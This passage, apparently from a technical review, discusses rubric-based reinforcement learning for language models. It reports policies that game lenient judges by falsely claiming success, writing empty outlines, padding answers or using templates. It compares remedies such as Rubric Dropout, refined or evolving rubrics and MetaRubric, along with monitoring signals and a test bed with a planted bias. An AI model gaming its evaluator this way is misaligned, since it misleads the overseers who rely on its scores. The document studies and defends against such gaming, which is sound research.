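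Regrading should cover a random sample of all answers, because a keyword search misses tricks that nobody has thought of. In another run, the model wrote outlines containing the instruction to "provide a quantitative example" but no such example, and the judge gave one of these outlines 30 out of 30 points. A search for claims of success could easily miss such an outline.

A random sample also shows whether the new instructions are too harsh on honest answers. Wang and colleagues report that the score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889 for a model trained differently, by matching the larger model's word probabilities on its own answers. But they flagged and regraded just 1.7 percent of that model's answers, so the small drop is weak evidence of how the stricter judge would treat the rest.

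### When every answer gets full marks

By step 600 of Wang and colleagues' run, all eight sampled answers got full credit on 41.2 percent of the prompts. Equal rubric scores give every answer an advantage of zero, so the policy learns nothing from the rubric on those prompts, although the developer still pays for eight judge calls. Other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, can then determine which answers training favours.

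Groups with one honest answer are worse. Suppose seven answers falsely claim success and score 1.000, while the eighth does the work and scores 0.648. Under the usual GRPO formula, the honest answer gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the others get about +0.4 each. Training then pushes the policy away from the only answer with any content. Once the policy stops producing such answers, the rubric score cannot bring them back.

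Full marks across a group can mean that the judge has failed, or that the prompt was easy and all eight answers are good. Regrading a few of these groups shows which. If the scores fall, the judge needs better instructions or a replacement. If they stay the same, the developer can drop the prompt or add harder criteria.

### What a better judge can't repair

None of these checks adds a criterion missing from the rubric. To catch shortcuts, Wang and colleagues instruct the judge to look for claims without substance and not to penalise ordinary mistakes or hallucinations. The judge would therefore still give credit for an invented cause in a reply to the headache question. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-OSS-120B shows the same limit, because rubric-free judges still preferred the untrained model.

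A more exact judge can even increase narrowing when a criterion is badly worded. The rubric for nursemaid's elbow, mentioned earlier, requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A lenient judge might accept "loose ligaments", but an exact one has to reject it, so the policy learns to repeat the phrase.

Before paying for a better judge, a developer can use the comparisons described earlier to check whether the judge or the rubric is the larger problem. A better judge should help if the reference panel finds much less improvement in the trained answers than the training judge does. If the panel prefers the trained answers when it grades with the rubric but not when it grades without it, the money is better spent on improving the criteria.

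## Changing which criteria count during training

The remedies described so far fix the rubric, the scoring rule and the judge before training starts. Another approach changes the reward during training, so a shortcut that earns credit at one step may earn nothing at the next. Some methods keep the criteria as written but vary which ones count, or how much. Others rewrite the criteria after comparing answers.

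### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, which adapts a common technique for training neural networks. Ordinary dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. At every training step, Rubric Dropout removes a random share of each prompt's criteria, keeping at least three, and scores the answers on those that remain. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method needs no extra judge calls and the developer can log the full score.

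The judge must score all the answers to a prompt on the same subset of criteria, because GRPO compares those scores with one another. Suppose a group contains two identical copies of Answer A, which only sends the headache patient to hospital. One copy would get 5/10 if scored on the referral, causes and hydration, while the other would get 0/7 if scored on causes, hydration and disclaimers. Training would then reward the first copy and penalise the second. With a shared subset, differences in score come only from the answers and the judge.

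### What the variance argument shows

Yang and colleagues explain why dropout might help with a short calculation. Let $f$ be the share of criteria dropped, and let $\delta_k$ be an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. The answer's lead over its group, $u$, is the sum of $w_k\delta_k$ over the criteria that remain. Averaged over random subsets,

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \text{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

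Suppose two answers each lead their group by 6 points on the full rubric. One gets its whole lead from a single criterion, and the other leads by 1 point on each of six. With half the criteria dropped at random, both lead by 3 points on average. But the first answer's lead is either 6 or 0, a standard deviation of 3, while the second's has a standard deviation of 1.2. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of single-criterion tricks more than it slows broad improvement. They present this as intuition, not an established mechanism.

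The formula treats tricks and essential instructions the same way. Answer A scores higher than Answer B only on the referral, so dropout makes the signal for sending someone to hospital especially noisy. Dropout also doesn't change which answer leads on average, so a rubric that wrongly favours Answer B will still tend to favour it.

That second point holds only before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as the researchers acknowledge. If a group contains only A and B, and three of the five criteria are kept, four of the ten possible subsets favour A, four favour B and two give a tie. GRPO gives the winner of a two-answer group an advantage of +1 whatever the margin, so B's advantage is +1 under the full rubric but averages zero across the subsets. Dropout can therefore change the direction of training as well as add noise, but the effect depends on the rubric and the group.

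### How much dropout helped

The table shows how dropout changed the reference judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, in percentage points, compared with the fixed-rubric runs described earlier.

| Model | Medicine, 30% dropped | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, 30% dropped | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +1.0 | +2.0 | +6.4 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.7 | +3.0 | +5.3 | +2.1 |
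| Qwen3-1.7B | +1.7 | 0.0 | +2.4 | +3.4 |

The gains in science are fairly convincing, but those in medicine may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B medical model twice with the same settings, including 50 percent dropout. The late averages were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout, so the second run shows no gain. The two runs differed by more than any medical gain in the table.

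For the 8B models, the improvement came mostly from substantive criteria. At step 600, half dropout raised the pass rate on medical criteria about the patient's context from 31.3 to 44.0 percent, while the rate for communication barely changed. In science, the pass rate on criteria that require a comparison rose from 41.9 to 55.9 percent. The training judge also gave undeserved credit less often when models were trained with dropout. At step 600, it did so on 37.9 percent of all medical criteria with half dropout, compared with 41.5 percent without dropout.

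In medicine, the researchers tried five dropout rates with the 8B model. Rates from 20 to 50 percent raised the late average by 0.4 to 2.0 points, and 60 percent lowered it by 0.5. The researchers think the criteria left at 60 percent no longer covered all aspects of quality. This explanation is plausible for a short rubric, but a half-point loss in one run is weak evidence of a threshold.

They also note that $f(1-f)$ is largest at 50 percent, the rate that worked best. This agreement means little, because GRPO's division removes the common factor $1-f$. What matters is therefore the noise relative to the average lead, which grows with $\sqrt{f/(1-f)}$ and keeps rising beyond 50 percent.

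### Dropout compared with stopping at the peak

The best scores with and without dropout were much closer than the late averages. At 8B, the best medical checkpoint scored 31.5 with half dropout and 31.2 without, and the best science checkpoint scored 69.8 with it and 67.5 without. Stopping the plain science run at its peak would give a model that scored ten points higher than the dropout run's late average of 57.4.

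Dropout also slowed the decline without preventing it. After its peak, the science score fell by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. In these runs, dropout mainly reduced the harm from training for too long, which is useful to a developer who can run a reference judge only occasionally.

Dropout did better in a separate test. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained Qwen3-4B with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and compared dropout with the weighted sum on four benchmarks. Dropout raised the best score on all four, by 1.6 to 3.5 points, so it would have helped even a developer who stopped training at the right time. Their training judge was newer than Yang and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini, and their scores declined less, but the two studies don't show whether that explains the difference.

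### Dropping duplicates together

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because one copy can still reward a habit when the other is dropped. If each criterion is dropped independently with a probability of 50 percent, two duplicates are dropped together only 25 percent of the time. Block Dropout drops them as a unit, which raises this to 50 percent. For $r$ duplicates and a drop probability of $f$, the chance of dropping them all is $f^r$ with independent dropout and $f$ with Block Dropout.

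Yang and colleagues form the blocks once, before training, by linking criteria whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.62. With a threshold of 0.60, the blocks often contained criteria that covered the same topic but had different requirements. A limit on block size prevents long chains of loosely related criteria from forming one large block.

Duplication among the criteria considerably weakened the effect of dropping some of them. In science answers to eight prompts, dropping half the criteria independently of one another removed only about 20 percent of the variation in reward, because scores on the remaining criteria mostly rose and fell with scores on the missing ones. The researchers estimate that dropping them in blocks would remove about 30 percent.

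Block Dropout beat independent dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. This consistency is better evidence than the size of any single gain. The largest gain, for the 4B medical model, depends on the choice of runs. The two block runs scored 25.1 and 25.9, and the two independent runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, so the averages differ by less than a point.

Dropping a block can also remove a rubric's only safeguard. In the rubric on nursemaid's elbow, the two criteria that call for a brief answer focused on the age range form one block. When that block is dropped, nothing in the reward discourages padding. Yang and colleagues suggest giving some criteria a dropout rate of zero, but they haven't tested this. Criteria against false claims and needless material would be good candidates, as would criteria for essential instructions.

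### Giving more weight to criteria that divide the answers

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, take nearly the opposite approach. Their method, POW3R, shifts weight toward criteria that some sampled answers meet and others don't, since a criterion that all or none of the answers meet cancels out of the advantage. If a share $p$ of the answers meet a criterion, the variance of the verdicts is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the answers meet it.

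Yang and colleagues tested POW3R on the 8B medical model. POW3R's late average was 27.0, compared with 28.2 for the fixed weights, and it trailed at every matched checkpoint. They suggest that POW3R may put the most pressure on criteria the policy is learning to exploit. For example, as a trick spreads from a few answers to nearly all of them, POW3R boosts its criterion most when half the answers use it.

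This result doesn't settle whether reweighting works, because it comes from one run and the difference is smaller than the gap between the repeated dropout runs. Yang and colleagues also tested a modified version that left out the original's smoothing of weights over successive visits to a prompt and its balancing of weights within categories of criteria. Utkarsh Tyagi and Yunzhong He co-wrote both papers, so the test was not purely one group evaluating a rival's method.

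*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) instead found a small benefit from POW3R, which beat ordinary GRPO by 0.9 points on both of the paper's average scores. The paper's own method uses a model from educational testing that describes how hard a question is and how well it separates stronger from weaker pupils. The method predicts these two properties for each criterion from its text. It beat ordinary GRPO by 1.7 points, and its typical answers were 11 to 48 percent shorter. Both averages measure how much of a rubric the answers satisfy, so POW3R could help a policy meet criteria and still leave it more prone to exploiting a weak judge late in training.

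### Balancing the dimensions of a rubric

The total score can also rise while scores on some criteria fall. Xia and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to sort the criteria for chat prompts into five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. During ordinary training, the total score rose while the score for communication style stagnated. Criteria about conciseness make up a third of that dimension's weight, and their score fell steadily.

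The five scores tend to move together, so the researchers also subtracted from each score the part that scores earlier in the list could predict. After this adjustment, factual reliability and style clearly declined. The adjusted scores depend on the order of the list, so the fall in the unadjusted conciseness score is the firmer finding.

Their remedy, Fair-Race Dimension Aggregation, makes answers compete separately in each dimension. If $r_{i,d}$ is answer $i$'s score in dimension $d$, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the group's mean and standard deviation there, the combined score is

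$$R_i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{r_{i,d}-\mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

where $D$ is the number of dimensions that the prompt's rubric covers. GRPO then standardises $R_i$ within the group as usual. A dimension with twelve criteria now counts no more than one with two. The table gives average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | ResearchQA | GPQA-Diamond | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
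| Weighted sum | 67.4 | 79.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Dropout, 30% | 68.7 | 81.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| Dropout, 50% | 69.5 | 81.4 | 45.0 | 55.3 |
| Balanced dimensions | 72.5 | 83.2 | 49.7 | 55.7 |

The gain on GPQA-Diamond is the most informative because the benchmark has an answer key. The gain is large, but the benchmark is small and the researchers report no repeated runs on it. Balancing did no better than dropout in medicine, where the training rubrics already had the most even weights. This is consistent with uneven weights causing part of the damage.

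Averaging the dimensions without standardising them first lowered the Arena-Hard score to 64.8, below the weighted sum's score, because the dimension whose scores vary most then dominates the average. Balancing limited how much answers lengthened during training but didn't stop it. At step 600, answers were 13 percent shorter than under the weighted sum, but longer than the weighted sum's answers had been at step 400.

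Equal weights also discard the developer's priorities. If a developer divides the headache rubric into referral, content and headings, and compares only Answers A and B, A wins one dimension and B wins two. B still comes out ahead, and headings now count as much as sending the person to hospital. If headings and content form a single dimension, A and B tie. A developer who uses this method should choose the dimensions as carefully as the weights, and could keep a gate on anything essential.

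Xia and colleagues also tried to fill gaps in the rubric with a reward model trained on people's preferences. They subtracted the part of its score that the rubric's dimensions already predicted and treated the rest as one more dimension. This raised the late average on Arena-Hard to 79.6, but the reward model alone reached 77.1, so it supplied most of the improvement. Adding the reward model to the balanced dimensions without the subtraction gave 78.1.

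Reward models are still not a safe replacement for rubrics. In *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026), the policy trained with a reward model from the same Skywork series performed worst in the main comparison. It averaged 59.7 percent on twelve benchmarks of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills, while the policy trained with rubrics written by GPT-4.1 averaged 66.7 percent. A model that predicts which chat answer people prefer may judge poorly whether code runs.

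### Refining criteria with excellent answers

Reweighting can't reward something that no criterion mentions. To decide which missing criteria matter most, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out which scoring errors do the most harm. They assume that the true quality of the untrained model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that the rubric may put those answers in the wrong order but gives scores with the same even spread. Training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then multiplies the probability of an answer with score $u$ by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers with score $u$, the average quality after ideal training is

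$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

The distance the policy moves from its starting point depends only on $\beta$, not on the rubric's errors. With $\beta = 0.1$, about 63 percent of the trained model's answers come from the top tenth of rubric scores and less than 1 percent from the bottom half, so errors among low-scoring answers hardly matter. The researchers conclude that a rubric must above all distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones.

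The formula supports a slightly different conclusion, because it gives the most weight to answers with the highest rubric scores, which need not be the best answers. If a rubric's only error were to reverse the order of the best tenth of answers, even the strongest optimisation would leave average quality at 0.9. Quality falls severely only if a poor answer scores near the top, as when Answer B beats Answer A. Comparing two excellent answers may not reveal that kind of error. The theorem also assumes that equally good answers get equal scores, but rubrics often score them differently.

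The refinement loop runs before training:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a rubric from the prompt alone.
2. The judge scores a pool of answers from stronger models, and a program picks the two with the highest scores.
3. GPT-4.1 compares them and adds, splits or rewrites criteria so that the rubric separates them.
4. The process repeats with the new rubric, for four comparisons in the full version.

Two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms had received the same score, so the loop added a criterion requiring the answer to mention urgent imaging, which only one of them did. The finished rubric stays fixed throughout training, so the policy can still learn to exploit it.

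The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on medical prompts with each type of rubric. The win rates are against Qwen3-8B, which its developer had already tuned. The last column shows how often the rubric picked the better of two strong answers, with ties counted as errors.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate, medicine | HealthBench | Correct on strong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 30.0 | 40.3% |
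| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1 | 42.2% |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6 | 45.8% |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5 | 49.2% |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4% | 35.1 | 47.9% |

With better and more varied examples, the win rate on general prompts rose from 31.3 to 39.7 percent on one set and from 29.7 to 35.1 percent on another. In longer medical runs, models trained on the initial rubrics began to decline after about 60 steps, while those trained on the fully refined rubrics began to decline after about 160.

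The last two rows don't quite fit the theory, because drawing on several models improved the policy but slightly lowered accuracy on strong pairs. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the criteria and judged the win rates, which may have favoured its own standards. Another comparison does support the method, however. When *RubricArmor* tested several ways of writing rubrics on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Chasing the Tail was the strongest competitor on AlpacaEval 2.0. RubricArmor's length-adjusted win rate was 6.6 percent higher in relative terms.

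The type of new criterion matters for narrowing. The most common refinement, at 16.7 percent, required an explicit statement or justification. Only 6.6 percent of refinements added penalties, and those came more often from comparing weaker answers. Strong answers seldom contain the errors that a trained policy will make, so a developer should include some of the policy's own bad answers in the comparisons.

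### Finding new criteria at every step

Online elicitation uses the policy's own answers to find new criteria. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from a control, either the initial model or the policy at the previous step. For each pair, o3-mini lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the prompt's rubric before the policy update.

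In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers earn full marks, but one adds a needless remark about how the resulting solid dissolves in acid. Comparing them could yield a criterion against irrelevant detail. One criterion that the method found during training was against over-specifying and listing too much.

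The baseline was a fixed rubric written by people, with about 10 criteria for each general prompt. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Fixed human rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Human rubric with general criteria added | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
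| Criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Online, compared with the initial model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| Online, compared with the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

The fixed rubric's gain of 16.4 points on AlpacaEval disappears in the length-adjusted column. Online elicitation still beats the fixed rubric by 2.4 to 3.5 points after the adjustment, much less than the 8.6 points without it. Adding one fixed list of general criteria to every rubric does almost as well as the previous-step version.

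On expert science prompts judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, online elicitation raised the win rate from 51.8 percent to 61.0 percent when the control was the initial model, and to 56.5 percent when it was the model from the previous step. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2 percent to at most 38.1 percent, a gain of about four questions.

The researchers also prove that the error in a training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. The proof assumes that a true set of criteria exists and that the rubric contains part of it. A new criterion reduces the bound only if it belongs to that set. If o3-mini invents a criterion for a trivial difference, that criterion adds an error that the bound doesn't cover.

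Changing the criteria may be more necessary when the model has to find information itself. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics to train a research assistant that searches the web and must support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence. A rubric written beforehand can't list useful findings its author didn't know about, so it may give a well-supported discovery no credit.

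### Revising the rubric between stages

*MetaRubric* changes existing criteria instead of adding new ones, because the researchers found that judges gave credit for missing content. They took 1,000 answers that the judge had marked as correct and had GPT-5.5 delete the content a criterion required. As the judge, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent.

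During each stage of training the rubric stays fixed. The judge scores each criterion on whether the answer meets it, contains the required content and has evidence for it, and the lowest of the three counts. At the end of the stage, the program adjusts the weights. Criteria of similar importance that respond in the same way to a changed fact in the prompt form a group $g$, and its weight changes by a factor $e^{\tau_g}$, where

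$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar{L})$$

Here $L_g$ is how often the policy fails the group's criteria, $\bar{L}$ is the average over all groups, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. A group gains weight when the policy fails its criteria more often than average, but limits prevent an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one.

A language model then reads the policy's answers and proposes clearer wording for one ambiguous criterion. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts the revision only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate review confirms that it preserves the original requirement. During training on HealthBench, 45.2 percent of the criteria changed at least once.

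Compared with GRPO and a static judge, MetaRubric raised accuracy on HealthBench-Hard by 2.5 to 3.2 points across three models. On PubMedQA, a set of research questions answered yes, no or maybe, it gained 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points. These gains include the effects of other changes, such as the evidence scores and extra training prompts with one fact altered. When the researchers froze the rubric and its weights but kept those other changes, the 4B model's HealthBench-Hard score fell by 3.2 points, to slightly below its score with ordinary GRPO. This suggests that revising the rubric helps, although each result comes from one seed.

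Switching to Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, is simpler and achieved most of the same improvement. It came within 1.8 points of MetaRubric on PubMedQA for all three models, and on HealthBench-Hard it beat MetaRubric with the 4B model, 13.3 to 13.0. A developer should therefore try a different training algorithm before building a system for revising rubrics.

The final rubric helped little when the 4B model was trained on it from the start. The model scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.8 before training and 13.0 with MetaRubric. The researchers suggest that criteria suited to errors late in training may be less useful at the beginning. If so, developers can't expect a rubric revised during one run to work well from the start of the next.

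### Costs and new risks

| Method | Extra work | When |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric Dropout | Choose a random subset | Every step |
| Block Dropout | Group similar criteria | Once, before training |
| Balanced dimensions | Classify every criterion | Once, before training |
| Chasing the Tail | Collect strong answers and compare four pairs per prompt | Before training |
| Online elicitation | Compare eight pairs per prompt and remove duplicates | Every step |
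| MetaRubric | Grade errors, propose a revision and check it | After each stage |

Rezaei and colleagues made three passes through 1,500 general prompts, which implies about 36,000 comparisons by o3-mini. The control answers and the longer rubrics add to the computation needed for sampling and judging. Dropout adds almost none by comparison, so it is the easier method to try first.

Changing the criteria also makes scores from different training steps hard to compare. Answer B scores 8/13 on the original headache rubric. If the developer adds a 5-point criterion that B fails, the same answer scores 8/18, and its score falls from 62 to 44 percent. The reward curve can therefore fall while the policy improves, or rise because the new criteria are easy. The developer should keep a fixed copy of the original rubric and a separate set of held-out criteria, and grade every checkpoint on both. Rezaei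 and colleagues likewise left their evaluation rubrics unchanged.

Changing the criteria during training can let old habits return. In online elicitation, the extra criteria for a prompt start from an empty list each time the prompt comes up, so a trick found in one comparison will earn credit again if it isn't found in the next. Comparing the policy with its previous step can also miss a habit that develops gradually, because the habit will appear in both sets of answers. The initial model is a better control for finding such habits, even though the two versions of the method had similar benchmark scores. Useful new criteria could be saved for the next time the prompt comes up, but the rubric would then grow and need regular checks for duplicates.

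Models that write criteria can also miss the same errors as the judge. If neither model can detect that a listed cause of headache is false, the one writing criteria won't add a criterion against it, and the judge wouldn't enforce one. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, both the model that wrote criteria and the training judge came from OpenAI. Using models from different companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because different judges often make the same mistakes.

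The risk is greatest in EvoLM, by Li and colleagues, which trains a single Qwen3-8B model to write both the answers and the rubrics, switching between the two tasks every 50 steps. A rubric earns a reward when it helps a small, fixed judge give higher scores to the better answer in a pair. For some pairs, the method assumes that a later answer is better than an earlier one. If the model has begun to pad its answers, it can earn a reward for writing criteria that favour padding.

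EvoLM nevertheless averaged 69.3 percent on the twelve benchmarks, compared with 66.7 percent when the rubrics came from GPT-4.1 and 67.5 percent when they came from an untrained Qwen3-8B. Most of those benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so the gain is unlikely to come only from a lenient judge. The results are weaker evidence about medical advice or essays, where padding does more harm. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also trains the rubric writer by reinforcement learning, so the same question applies there.

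For tasks without an answer key, people need to check some of the new criteria before they affect many updates. Criteria that have large weights or recur across prompts are the most useful to check. As in the audit of candidate rubrics, an expert should judge each criterion by comparing answers that do and don't meet it, not by reading its wording.

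## Monitoring a training run and deciding when to stop

A developer who tests only the finished model can't tell when it went wrong and may have no good checkpoint to go back to. In the medical runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training lowered the model's score on the physicians' criteria by 32 points. About 20 of those points were lost by step 50, the first checkpoint, and much of that loss may have come earlier. A model that loses little at first can still lose much more later. The model trained with ProRubric lost only 5.5 points by step 50, from 55.8 to 50.3, but finished at 35.3.

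### What to log and how often

| When | What to log | What a change can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | Rubric score, before any length penalty | Progress on the training reward |
| Every step | Answer length and the share of answers that hit the limit | Padding or unfinished answers |
| Every step | Share of groups whose answers all score the same | A reward that no longer teaches anything |
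| Every check | Both judges' scores for the same answers | Errors by the training judge |
| Every check | Score on held-out criteria | Gaps in the rubric |
| Every second check | Rubric-free comparison with the untrained model | An overall loss |

The log should record the length penalty separately. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* subtracted up to half a point for answers longer than 4,096 tokens, from a reward that otherwise ranged from 0 to 1. If the log shows only the final reward, a policy that shortens its answers can seem to be improving their content.

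Late in a run, the score on the training prompts is of little use for judging the model. Yang and colleagues report that their 8B medical model averaged 98.0 percent on its training rubrics over steps 400 to 600, while it scored 28.2 percent on HealthBench-Hard under the reference judge. The two figures come from different prompts and rubrics, so the gap between them doesn't measure exploitation, but someone watching only the training reward would have thought the run was nearly perfect.

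Steps are a poor unit for scheduling checks because their size varies between runs. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, each step used 512 answers, so the first 50 steps used 25,600. Mahmoud and colleagues used about 2,000 answers per step and a learning rate roughly four times as high. They ran a check every 25 steps, or about every 50,000 answers. That interval would have been too long to catch the early drop in the other study.

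A reasonable schedule is to check the model before training, after 5,000, 10,000 and 25,000 answers, and every 50,000 after that. With 300 prompts per check, a run of a million answers needs about 7,200 extra gradings. Yang and colleagues paid about 20 times as much per token for their reference judge as for their training judge. At that ratio, one reference judge would add about 14 percent to the cost of judging. The prompts and sampling settings should be the same for every check. The developer should also sample and grade the untrained model's answers several times to see how much each score varies by chance.

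### The gap between judges

The gap between judges is the training judge's score minus the reference judge's score for the same answers. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that only the training judge marks as met. If every criterion has the same weight, the gap equals the overclaim fraction minus the share of all criteria that only the reference judge marks as met.

Suppose the two judges grade 1,000 criteria. Both accept 330, only the training judge accepts 270, and only the reference judge accepts 20. The training judge's score is 60 percent and the reference judge's is 35 percent, so the gap is 25 points, while the overclaim fraction is 27 percent. The gap can understate the disagreement because criteria that only the reference judge accepts offset some of the overclaims. In Yang and colleagues' 8B medical run without dropout, the late averages were 40.3 points for the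 gap and 40.4 percent for the overclaim fraction, which suggests that when the judges disagreed, the training judge was nearly always the one that accepted the criterion.

A large gap between the training judge's score and the reference score doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the judge. If the training judge always gives 10 points too many, the gap is 10 points throughout the run, and the policy may still be improving. Yang and colleagues therefore look for the point at which the reference score falls while the training judge's score rises, rather than interpreting the size of the gap. A fixed bias can't move the two scores in opposite directions.

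Fixed error rates can't do so either. By the formula for random errors given earlier, the training judge's score rises and falls with the true score as long as its two error rates add up to less than 1. Suppose the reference judge is always right, and the training judge accepts 20 percent of unmet criteria and rejects 10 percent of met ones. If the reference score rises from 30 to 40 percent, the training judge's score rises from 41 to 48 percent, and the gap shrinks from 11 points to 8. A gap that widens while both scores rise is therefore an early hint that the error rates have changed.

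The test isn't conclusive, because the reference judge's errors may be the ones that changed. For example, a reference judge that overlooks material near the end of long answers will give lower scores as answers get longer, even if their content is no worse. Judges' error rates do change with the answers they grade. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that went from rejecting 68 percent of wrong answers to rejecting 17 percent as the model writing them got stronger. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, so they also examined which criteria the training judge credited too readily and how the answers changed. Both suggested that the model was relying on templates. A second reference judge from another company would provide a further check.

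Agreement between the judges doesn't prove that the model's outputs are good. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger judge, the two scores stayed close throughout, but the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model.

### The exploitation rate

The overclaim fraction covers every criterion, including those that the untrained model's answers already appeared to meet. The exploitation rate covers only what is new. Mahmoud and colleagues define it as the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that the reference panel rejects:

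$$E_t = \frac{\sum w\,N_t\,J_t}{\sum w\,N_t}$$

Here $N_t$ is 1 if the training judge credits a criterion at this checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, and $J_t$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it.

Suppose 200 criteria of equal weight gain credit between two checkpoints, and the panel rejects 78 of them, a rate of 39 percent. Later in the run, another 200 gain credit and the panel rejects 130, a rate of 65 percent. The training judge credits 200 new criteria both times, but the number that at least one panel member accepts drops from 122 to 70.

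Mahmoud and colleagues measured those rates early and late in medical training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In science, the rate rose from 63 to 75 percent. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend.

The rate can rise because real progress has slowed, even if the policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge. Each check uses freshly sampled answers, so some false credits come and go by chance. If each check turns up 60 new false credits and 140 new sound ones, the rate is 30 percent. If the sound ones then fall to 40, the rate rises to 60 percent, although the judge is making no more mistakes than before. In either case the policy is gaining less from further training, but the developer should also look at the overclaim fraction before attributing the rise to the judge.

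### A signal that needs no judge

Reference judges are expensive to run, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's probabilities. It compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Have the same policy compute the average log-probability per token of each answer, with the rubric still in view. Call this $\ell_{\text{rubric}}$.
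3. Remove the rubric and compute the average again for the same text. Call this $\ell_{\text{prompt}}$.
4. Subtract the first figure from the second, and average over all 3,000 answers:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}\big)$$

The result is normally negative, because the policy assigns the text a lower probability without the rubric that prompted it. Suppose the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it. The gap is −0.3, so a typical token is about 26 percent less likely without the rubric. If training brings the gap to −0.1, the policy has come closer to writing as it would with the rubric in its prompt. If the gap widens again to −0.2, the policy is moving away from the rubric-prompted answers, even if the training judge's score is still rising.

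In the four main runs, this measure's correlation with the reference panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. Any two measures that climb early in training will be correlated, so the position of the peak is a better test. The measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, while the training judge's score was highest at or near the end. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run at three model sizes, the two peaks coincided at step 250 for the 7B model and step 200 for the 14B model. For the 32B model, they came at steps 325 and 400.

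In those three runs, picking the checkpoint at this measure's peak would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for picking the checkpoint with the highest training score. The benefit was real but small. The researchers located the peaks after training had finished, but a developer monitoring a run would have to wait for several lower readings to know that a peak had passed.

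The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric in view got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in both runs with the weaker judge. The panel's score for those answers stayed between 75 and 83 percent in medicine and between 65 and 69 percent in science. Answers the policy wrote without the rubric in view never scored above 38 percent in medicine or 36 percent in science.

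The measure may still miss faults in the rubric, because its target is answers written to satisfy the rubric. If the rubric rewards padding, those answers will be padded too, and the gap will close as the policy learns to pad. The strong-judge medical run fits this account. The gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, but that checkpoint's answers lost to the untrained model's in the rubric-free comparison.

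### Planting a bias to see when training finds it

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when exploitation begins, so it is hard to tell whether an alarm came in time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment in which the start of exploitation can be dated. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a particular irrelevant trait. The researchers logged the score with and without this bonus, so the difference came entirely from the planted bias.

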